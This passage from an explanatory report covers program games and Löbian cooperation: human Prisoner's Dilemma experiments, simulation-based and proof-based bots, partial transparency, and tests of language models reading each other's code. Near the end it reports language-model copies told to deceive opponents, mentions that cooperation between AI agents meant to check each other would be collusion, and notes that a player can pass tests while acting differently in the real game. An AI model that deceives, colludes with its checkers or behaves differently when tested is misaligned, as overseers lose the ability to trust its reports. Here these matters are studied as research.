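*Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 72 students. Each played 150 games, 50 in each condition, with payoffs that varied slightly from game to game. The students read on a screen that the computer was matching them with anonymous opponents, but the opponents didn't exist. The table shows how often participants cooperated in the two experiments.

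| What the participant knew | *Thinking through uncertainty* | Xin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The other player defected | 3% | 19.9% |
| The other player cooperated | 16% | 30.1% |
| Nothing | 37% | 35.9% |

Someone with Alice's policy cooperates with a known cooperator and defects against a known defector. If the games in the different conditions were comparable, we can estimate how common this behaviour was. In the 1992 experiment, it accounted for at most 16% of choices, because participants cooperated with a known cooperator only 16% of the time. It accounted for at least 13%, because at most 3% would have cooperated with a defector as well. The same calculation gives a range of about 10% to 30% for the 2026 experiment.

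So most choices in both experiments went against Alice's policy, because participants usually defected when they were sure that the other player had cooperated. Löb's argument depends on the premise "if we're sure that everyone will cooperate, everyone will", which would usually be false in groups like these.

This doesn't show that people would reject the policy if others could see it. Alice has a reason to adopt it because Bob reads her program before he acts. The participants couldn't show anyone their policy, and they learned the other player's choice only after they could no longer influence it. An institution that publishes its rules for others to inspect is in a position more like Alice's.

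More surprisingly, the bottom row shows that participants cooperated more often when they didn't know the other player's choice than when they knew it, whether that choice was to cooperate or defect. This pattern, which psychologists call the disjunction effect, also limits how much of the cooperation could have been functionally Löbian. A participant who cooperated because she was sure the other player would cooperate should also have cooperated when told that he had. At least 21% of choices in 1992, and at least 6% in 2026, must have been ones where the participant would cooperate without information but defect against a known cooperator.

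One explanation of the effect, reported by Xin and colleagues, is that uncertain players don't think through both possibilities, and so fail to notice that defecting gives them a higher payoff in either case. Another is that they attend less to their own payoffs and more to the other player's. Shafir and Tversky also discussed what they called quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their own choice could influence the other player's, though they know it can't. In a program game, Alice's choice of program does influence what Bob's program does, so it would be reasonable for her to act on that assumption.

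Xin and colleagues looked for causes in how long the decisions took. They used a model in which a decision starts at a point between two boundaries, one for each choice, and drifts until it reaches one of them. They interpreted the starting point as an intuitive leaning and the speed of the drift as the strength of a deliberate preference. The leaning towards cooperation was weaker when participants knew that the other player had defected. It was about the same whether they knew that the other player had cooperated or did not know what he had chosen. The deliberate preference for defection was weaker when they did not know his choice than when they did.

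Participants therefore seem to have approached a stranger with the same initial goodwill as a known cooperator. People who expect cooperation by default would behave this way, so this result gives some support to the idea of functionally Löbian cooperation. But the researchers inferred the goodwill from choices and response times, so it may not reflect what participants expected. They also found that participants with a stronger general concern for others cooperated more in all three conditions, so some of the cooperation was probably like Alice's gift of food to Bob, which Critch doesn't count as Löbian.

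### Being told and merely expecting

Nasu and Maruyama argue that researchers have often confused expecting something with knowing it. If uninformed participants had all been as certain of the other player's choice as informed ones, their defection rate would have been between 84% and 97%, the rates observed when participants knew that choice. The actual rate was 63%. Some researchers concluded that people's choices violate the ordinary rules of probability and turned to models borrowed from quantum theory.

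In Nasu and Maruyama's alternative, each participant has her own degree of expectation, from 0 to 1, that the other player will defect, and most participants can be somewhere in the middle. For example, suppose 10% are certain of defection, 10% are certain of cooperation, and 80% are unsure. If the unsure participants defect 56% of the time, the overall defection rate is 63%, and the ordinary rules of probability hold.

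Nasu and Maruyama prove that the model can reproduce any three defection rates strictly between 0 and 100%. The results therefore don't refute classical probability, but they also can't count as evidence for the model, since it would have fitted any other rates in that range equally well. To test the model, researchers would have to measure what participants expected.

The distinction matters for Alice and Bob because Alice's policy lets her cooperate only when she is certain. If most uninformed people are in the middle, most of them would have to defect under this policy. Löb's argument is supposed to move two such players from the middle to certainty, but none of these experiments gave participants such an argument.

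In a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying. Such an experiment directly measures how many second players return cooperation. It differs from the informed conditions above because the first player knows that the second will see her move. Her cooperation is a visible act of trust, which may give him a reason to return it. But Löb's theorem solves a problem in which Alice and Bob each need to be sure of the other before either has moved. The sequential game removes that problem because the second player already knows the first player's move when he chooses.

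### Players who know the other's strategy

A player who can read another player's program knows how it would respond to anything she did. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) gave people this kind of knowledge in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants played against a computer and knew that it followed the Grim strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the game.

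The design makes the problem as simple as possible, since participants didn't have to guess what the opponent was thinking and had no reason to care about its welfare. Even so, only 1–3% of them played exactly as the theory of rational choice predicts in every repeated game. Even allowing for occasional slips, only 3–8% played as predicted at least 95% of the time.

These participants only had to work out the consequences of a one-sentence rule. Löb's argument is harder, because each player's rule refers to what the other can conclude about it. People will not necessarily find that argument just because they can see each other's policies. The computer scientists who predicted that two DUPOCs would defect had also seen the full rule.

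Readers of the affidavit have an easier task in one respect, since they only have to follow an argument that someone else has written down. An experiment could test whether this helps. Each participant in a pair would first make a binding promise to cooperate if they became sure that the other would, and would see the other's promise. Half of the pairs would also read and sign the four steps. If those pairs cooperated more, the argument would have had an effect beyond that of the promises. A third group could sign the version that predicts defection, to check whether participants were following the logic or just doing what the document predicted.

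### Self-fulfilling prophecies outside the laboratory

Critch and colleagues hope their framework will help explain self-fulfilling prophecies in social science. They list work on racial stereotypes, teachers' expectations, leadership, war and peace, and financial crises. In each, believing something can help make it true, which is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem with belief in place of proof.

In education, Lee Jussim and Kent Harber are among the researchers who have examined how and when students fulfil their teachers' expectations. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well might give her harder work and more attention, and the pupil might learn more as a result. But the pupil doesn't have to know what the teacher expects, and neither has to conclude anything about the other's next move. Studies of teachers can therefore show that an expectation affects someone else's behaviour, but not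 that people cooperate once they are sure that others will.

The effect is also hard to measure. A teacher may expect a pupil to do well because the pupil is good at the subject, and then the expectation comes true without having caused anything. To separate the effect of an expectation from its accuracy, researchers have to change the teacher's expectation without changing the pupil, for instance by giving teachers information about randomly chosen pupils.

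Currency crises look more like a game between reasoning players. If investors expect a country to devalue its currency, they sell it, which can force the devaluation. Critch and colleagues cite Maurice Obstfeld, who found conditions under which a balance-of-payments crisis may be purely self-fulfilling rather than the inevitable result of bad policy. They also cite a model by Costas Azariadis in which self-fulfilling prophecies make up between a third and a half of the possible pricing equilibria.

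If a crisis is self-fulfilling in this sense, the currency would have survived had investors expected it to, so the expectation of calm is self-fulfilling too. Löb's argument would prove that there will be a crisis if applied to the expectation of a crisis, and that there won't be one if applied to the expectation of calm. The pair of opposite affidavits had the same problem. An economist therefore needs to know something besides the logic, such as a rumour or a central bank's announcement, to explain why investors expected one outcome rather than the other.

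Economic models often assume that players know each other's strategies without explaining how. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in their approach because players in a program game know each other's strategies from reading each other's code. This is an improvement for modeling institutions that publish their rules, but it helps less with investors, who usually keep their strategies secret.

They also quote a caution from the economist Paul Krugman, who thought the currency crises of the 1990s made a weaker case for self-fulfilling crises than some researchers had argued. He wrote that it is generally very difficult to distinguish crises that "need not have happened" from those that reasonable worries about the future had made inevitable.

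The affidavit would raise the same difficulty. If two companies sign it and then cooperate, the prediction has come true, but they might have cooperated anyway because they had worked together for years or the inspections had reassured them. Testing whether the affidavit made a difference would require comparing them with similar companies that exchanged the same records but signed nothing.

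## Players that predict each other without proof

People seldom have proofs about each other. They predict what someone will do from his past behavior or by imagining themselves in his place, and they accept some risk of being wrong. Several models of program games let players predict each other in similar ways. In all of them, Alice can cooperate when Bob defects, which FairBot's proofs rule out. The models differ in how often this happens and whether Bob can gain by it.

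### Running the other player's program

The simplest way to predict a program is to run it, but two programs that each run the other never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that has a small chance, ε, of cooperating without looking at its opponent. Later papers call it the ε-grounded FairBot.

```
GroundedFairBot(ε)(opponent):
    with probability ε:
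        return C
    otherwise:
        run opponent(GroundedFairBot(ε))
        return the same action
```

Suppose that Alice and Bob both submit this program with ε = 0.05. Alice's program has a 5% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs Bob's program, which follows the same rule and may run Alice's again, and so on. The chance that this chain of runs continues past n programs is 0.95ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its average length is 20 programs, and only about one chain in 170 is longer than 100. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the program it ran, so both players cooperate without either program proving anything.

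Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat. The small chance of cooperating immediately corresponds to tit for tat's cooperative first move, and the simulation takes the place of the previous round.

To see whether Bob could do better with a different program, note that in this game Alice's cooperation always adds 2 points to Bob's payoff, and his own defection always adds 1. If his program cooperates with probability p against hers, hers cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95p. His average payoff is therefore

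2(0.05 + 0.95p) + (1 − p) = 1.1 + 0.9p.

His average payoff is highest when p = 1, where he gets 2 points. If he submits DefectBot, he gets 3 points 5% of the time and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.1. The pair of programs is therefore an equilibrium, and the same calculation works for any ε below one half.

Alice's program can still be exploited. Against DefectBot it cooperates 5% of the time, so she averages 0.95 instead of the 1 point she would get by always defecting. Her program makes more mistakes against an opponent that acts at random. Suppose Bob's program tosses a coin to decide. Alice's program runs it once and sees the result of one toss, but Bob's program tosses again when it chooses its real move. As a result, she cooperates while he defects in about 26% of games. Bob averages only 1.55 and would have done better to cooperate, so Alice is fairly safe from an opponent who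 wants points, but less so from one who is careless or wants to hurt her.

In exchange, her program can deal with opponents that a proof search can't, such as a program that always cooperates but has convoluted code. The grounded FairBot runs the code, gets cooperation as the output, and cooperates too. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives large neural networks as an example of programs about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful.

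Running time is a weakness of both methods. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, an online post, criticizes the grounded FairBot because it may run for a long time. Reducing ε to 0.001 would make DefectBot almost harmless, but the average chain would have 1,000 programs. That would still be much faster than an alphabetical search for proofs, although Critch and colleagues argue that a well-ordered proof search could be faster than simulation.

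### A prover against a simulator

Alice and Bob don't need to use the same method. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a grounded FairBot and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, and that this pair is an equilibrium. To see why, suppose Alice submits DUPOC(k) with a large k and Bob submits the grounded FairBot. Let p be the statement that Bob's program cooperates with Alice's, whatever random numbers it draws.

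1. Suppose that p has a proof of at most k characters. Then Alice's program finds it and cooperates.
2. Bob's program either cooperates at once or runs Alice's program and copies it. It cooperates in both cases, so p is true.
3. The proof system can carry out steps 1 and 2 for all large k. By the bounded Löb theorem, p has a short enough proof, and both programs cooperate.

Only Alice's program uses logic here. Bob's has no proof system and doesn't refer to provability, yet the argument that two DUPOCs cooperate works almost unchanged, because a program that copies its opponent behaves much like a second copy of that opponent. With a small modification, the grounded FairBot also cooperates with PrudentBot. A strict reasoner can therefore cooperate with one who proves nothing, which matters for the question of human reasoners. She still needs a proof about what he does, however, and she gets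 it from his code.

### More than two players

The grounded FairBot doesn't extend easily to three players. If Alice's program runs both Bob's and Carol's, and each of those also runs its two opponents' programs, every run starts 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of runs can grow without limit. Alice's program could instead pick one opponent at random and run only that opponent's program, but then she may not know whom to punish.

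*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives a three-player game in which simulating another player may not show whom to punish. Bob and Carol can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8 points and the others nothing. Alice can do nothing, or punish one of them by moving 3 points from that player to the other. If her program runs Bob's and Bob's defects, Bob may be the culprit, or his program may have run Carol's and defected because Carol's did.

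The paper solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, the count is 3. A program with a count of 0 acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened lists. Here the shortened lists start at 0.31, 0.88 and 0.02, and their counts are 2, 1 and 0. The count is lower in every nested run, so the process must end. The program then treats the results as a record of three earlier rounds, which shows who defected first.

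With a shared list of random numbers, programs of this kind can produce any average payoffs that the players could jointly achieve, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on her. If each program has its own random numbers, simulation can't produce every equilibrium that Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs can. It still lets all three players cooperate in the game above, because each player's choice there adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff. Exactly which equilibria simulation can produce without a shared list is an open question.

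People often try to predict each other in a similar way. Alice imagines how Bob would act toward her and responds to that. But she is running her own model of Bob, while all the results above assume that the simulated program is the same one that makes the real move. They also assume that this program can't distinguish a simulation from the real game, whereas a human Bob who knows that Alice is testing him can behave well during the test and then act differently in the real game.

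### A proof about probabilities

The probabilistic version of DUPOC also tolerates some defection, but it still requires a formal proof. With q = 0.9 and a large k, two copies each prove that the other cooperates at least 90% of the time, so each cooperates 90% of the time.

How often both players cooperate depends on how their random numbers are related. The bound of 2q − 1, here 80%, is the worst case, in which the two never defect in the same game. Critch and colleagues add that the figure rises to q², or 81%, if the random numbers are independent.

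The claim of unexploitability covers only the ordinary DUPOC. With independent random numbers, Alice cooperates while Bob defects in 9% of games. Soundness still protects her average payoff, because if her program finds a proof, Bob's program cooperates at least 90% of the time, and she averages at least 2 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9 points.

Bob has no reason to change his program either. If it cooperated less than 90% of the time, there would be no proof that it reaches 90%, so Alice's program would defect and he would get at most 1 point. If it cooperated more often than that, he would lose some of the extra points he gets from defecting, and her program would still cooperate 90% of the time. The two programs are therefore in equilibrium at 1.9 points each, slightly less than the 2 points that two DUPOCs get.

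Critch and colleagues offer this result as evidence that cooperation doesn't depend on the rigidity of logic. The result shows that the outcome need not be certain, but the program still accepts only a formal proof, so its reasoning is just as rigid.

### Players with expectations

Alice can also be uncertain about what a deterministic program will do, because she may not have time to finish the long calculation that determines whether it plays C or D. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as "this program plays C", and revises them as it computes. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that gives the probability that a program will take an action, even if that program uses the same oracle.

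According to *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, a post whose author calls it hand-wavy, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved from proof-based players to these tools. Löb's theorem doesn't apply in the new framework, which partly removes the obstacle it creates for reasoners who want to trust themselves. But without the theorem, the researchers also lost the argument that makes two FairBots cooperate. Suppose that Alice and Bob each cooperate if they think the other is at least 90% likely to do so. They could both be confident of cooperation and cooperate, or both expect defection and defect, and their predictions would be correct either way. Without something like Löb's theorem, the rule alone doesn't determine which happens.

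The post discusses NicerBot, a program that cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects of its opponent, say 0.05 higher. Two NicerBots can predict each other correctly only if both always cooperate, since otherwise each would have to be more likely to cooperate than the other. Mutual defection is therefore no longer consistent.

But NicerBot is not a best response to itself. If Bob submits a program that cooperates 95% of the time, Alice's NicerBot cooperates 100% of the time, while Bob still defects in one game out of 20, so he averages 2.05 instead of 2. The program can avoid this flaw by cooperating with probability 0.05 + 0.95p when it expects its opponent to cooperate with probability p. It then cooperates 100% of the time only if its opponent does. This is the grounded FairBot's rule with an oracle in place of the simulation, so by the same calculation as before,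 Bob does best by always cooperating.

### Payor's lemma with probabilities

Payor's lemma requires less than Löb's theorem does, so its proof might still work for expectations. Let □x now mean that a player gives x a probability above 0.9.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem fails under this reading. It needs to combine two beliefs that may both be uncertain, and a player can give "p" and "if p then q" a probability of 0.92 each while giving q only 0.84. Payor's proof never combines uncertain beliefs. It needs only two rules:

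1. A statement that has been proved gets a probability above 0.9.
2. If x provably implies y, then y gets at least as high a probability as x.

Any consistent assignment of probabilities satisfies both rules. If the players' logic can also prove that their probabilities satisfy the rules, all six lines of Payor's proof hold, and players who follow the matching policy cooperate. A logical inductor is only guaranteed to approach consistency over time, so it might still break one of the rules when it has to act.

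This policy has a serious problem, which comes from the form of the statement that Alice has to believe. She cooperates if she gives a probability above 0.9 to "if I give mutual cooperation a probability above 0.9, it will happen". Suppose she is playing DefectBot and knows it:

1. She gives mutual cooperation a probability of 0.
2. She knows her own probabilities, so she is sure that the "if" half of the statement is false.
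3. That makes the whole statement true, so she is sure of it.
4. By her policy, she cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0.

A program that uses Peano Arithmetic avoids this because the system can't prove that a statement is unprovable, so step 2 has no counterpart. People often know roughly how confident they are, which would be a disadvantage here. Alice could instead estimate how likely cooperation is given that she expects it. But rule 2 doesn't ensure that this conditional probability is at least as high as the probability of cooperation itself, so Payor's proof doesn't cover it.

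### Partial knowledge of the opponent

All of these programs can read or run their opponent's complete code, but institutions usually know much less about each other. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent, which is a list of possible programs with a probability for each. A fixed rule, the transparency map, determines which belief each opponent produces. At one extreme, the belief identifies the opponent exactly, which gives the usual program game. At the other, the belief is the same for every opponent, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

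The researchers adapt DUPOC to beliefs as follows:

1. For each program on the list, search for a proof that it would cooperate if its own belief identified its opponent exactly.
2. Add up the probabilities of the programs for which the search succeeds.
3. Cooperate if the total is at least α, a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers call the caution level.

Suppose that Alice's program receives the belief that its opponent is DUPOC with probability 0.8 and DefectBot with probability 0.2, and that α is 0.8. Her program finds a proof for DUPOC, so the total is 0.8 and it cooperates. The proof about DUPOC is correct, but if the opponent is DefectBot, Alice gets the worst payoff.

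Even if Bob runs the program that the proof is about, it may not behave as the proof implies. The proof covers what Bob's program does when it has identified Alice's, but in the game it has only a belief about which program she runs, and it may defect because that belief isn't strong enough. Similarly, an institution with a sincere policy of returning cooperation could fail to cooperate with Alice if her records were hard to read.

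Reading an opponent's program also helps only if it reveals how the opponent will act. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if she can always replace her program with one that looks the same to her opponent but takes whichever action she likes. They prove that when both players can do this, the equilibria in which neither player randomises have exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. They give the example of a player who sees only how the other's program behaves on a fixed set of tests. The tests prevent cheating only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real game.

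### How much transparency is enough

Duclaux and colleagues then varied what the programs could learn about their opponents and measured how much they cooperated. They used eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, CooperateBot and DefectBot, and defined transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's belief removes. In one version, a program could mistake its opponent for one that behaves similarly, and in the other, for one with similar-looking code. For each of 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution, they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which successful programs spread.

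Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With beliefs based on behaviour and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Below such thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled without settling.

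More cautious programs needed more transparency. At a caution level of 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.14 for beliefs based on behaviour and 0.07 for beliefs based on code. At a caution level of 1, where programs require certainty, only full transparency was enough. Requiring certainty therefore protects a player but rules out almost all the cooperation that partial knowledge would allow.

The exact thresholds depend on the researchers' choices. A program that compares a total with a fixed number switches from defection to cooperation all at once, so sudden jumps are likely with only eight programs. The results also assume that some proofs of unknown length exceed the limit. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but not through a single threshold. The researchers leave open whether more transparency can ever remove an equilibrium, since it changes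 the input to both programs. They are interested in AI agents meant to check each other's work. Cooperation between such agents would be collusion, so the designer would want less transparency.

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass apply a related idea to players who don't submit programs. They call players translucent if each thinks the others might detect a change in her plans. Suppose Alice plans to cooperate and expects Bob to cooperate too. She thinks that if she switched to defection, he would notice with probability t and defect as well. Switching would give her 3(1 − t) + t = 3 − 2t points on average, and cooperating gives her 2, so she has no reason to switch if t is at least one half.

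Translucency describes two people across a table better than any program game does. It also gives a player a good reason to act as if her choice influenced the other's. Shafir and Tversky's students acted this way without such a reason. Critch and colleagues agree that partial transparency is more typical of human institutions and creates more opportunities for cooperation. But they note that the theory requires players to have common knowledge that they are all rational, even in situations that would arise only if someone had acted differently, and that present-day institutions may not meet this condition.

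Translucency also gives Alice no guarantee of what Bob will do. Her belief that he can read her keeps her from defecting, but if he hides his intentions better than she does, he can defect unnoticed while she cooperates.

### Language models that read each other's programs

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* suggests that the programs in a program game could be prompts, which people write in ordinary language and a language model interprets. A policy such as "cooperate if you are convinced that the other player will" would then count as a program, and the model would have to decide what is convincing. The closest experiments covered here use computer code instead of prompts, but a language model reads the code without a proof system.

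In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models can predict what such programs do. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked 12 models whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To check whether the models relied on descriptive names such as "TitForTat", they repeated the test after removing comments and replacing every name with a meaningless string. The table shows how often three of the models answered correctly.

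| Model | Original code | Names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 41.5% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4.1, answering at once | 78.4% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| o4-mini, which reasons before answering by default | 87.6% | 84.2% |

Scrambling the names made little difference to the best models, and step-by-step reasoning helped a great deal. Both results suggest that the models were working out what the code does. They don't rule out memory, because scrambling leaves the structure of the code unchanged, and a model may recognise a well-known strategy from that. A coin toss is also too weak a baseline for the scores, because a model that always answered "yes" would do well if most of the strategies cooperate. The published scores don't include that comparison. All the models date from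 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Even a perfect score would fall far short of what Alice needs. The question was how a strategy behaves against a program that always cooperates, and one can answer it by following the code for ten rounds. But when two DUPOCs meet, following the code leads to the regress that Löb's theorem resolves.

In the second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other in matches of ten stages. At each stage, each copy wrote a plan in English and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds. From the second stage on, each copy could read the other's previous program before writing its next one. The programs could also read each other while playing. The researchers gave the copies one of three aims: to maximise their payoff, to maximise it without deceiving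 or exploiting the opponent, or to maximise it using deception where that helped.

They used two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets 1 point for taking a coin of her own colour and loses 2 points when her opponent takes one. Tit for tat and similar strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma appear throughout the literature that models train on, but the Coin Game requires less familiar strategies.

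Copies with the honest aim lost some points to the other two kinds, but not many, and the deceptive copies didn't do much better than their opponents. When the researchers used the average payoffs to simulate a population, the copies that simply maximised their payoff took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive copies could take over, depending on the starting mix. So reading each other's code didn't reliably lead to cooperation, and the honest copies could still be exploited.

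The evidence on whether the models reasoned about their opponents is mixed. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first stage, and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler and turned into variants of tit for tat, which depends only on past moves. This could be a learned habit, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that texts about strategy in the training data may have affected the results. It could also be a sensible choice, since tit for tat works well in a repeated game and is hard to exploit.

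The model could still take its opponent into account even though its programs read the opponent's code less often. After the first stage, it could study the opponent's last program before writing its own, so its program had less need to read the opponent's code during play. GPT-4o, another language model, classified only 9.9% of the later programs as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous one, but it may have identified reactions that weren't there.

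The Coin Game offers better evidence of reasoning, because its programs grew more complex over most of the match. In one case, a deceptive copy wrote a program that listed its possible moves, simulated how a greedy opponent would reply to each, and chose the move with the best result. The program predicted by simulation, but it simulated an assumed opponent rather than the program it was playing against.

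Both games last for many rounds, so a program can rely on its opponent's past behaviour. Alice and Bob play only once, so their only evidence is each other's code. An experiment with their game could give models two conditional policies with unfamiliar structure and ask for a move and a reason. If the models cooperated with DUPOC-like policies but defected against programs that only resemble them, habit would be a less likely explanation. The researchers also didn't use formal verification, and they leave open whether code written by language models can meet machine-checkable standards.
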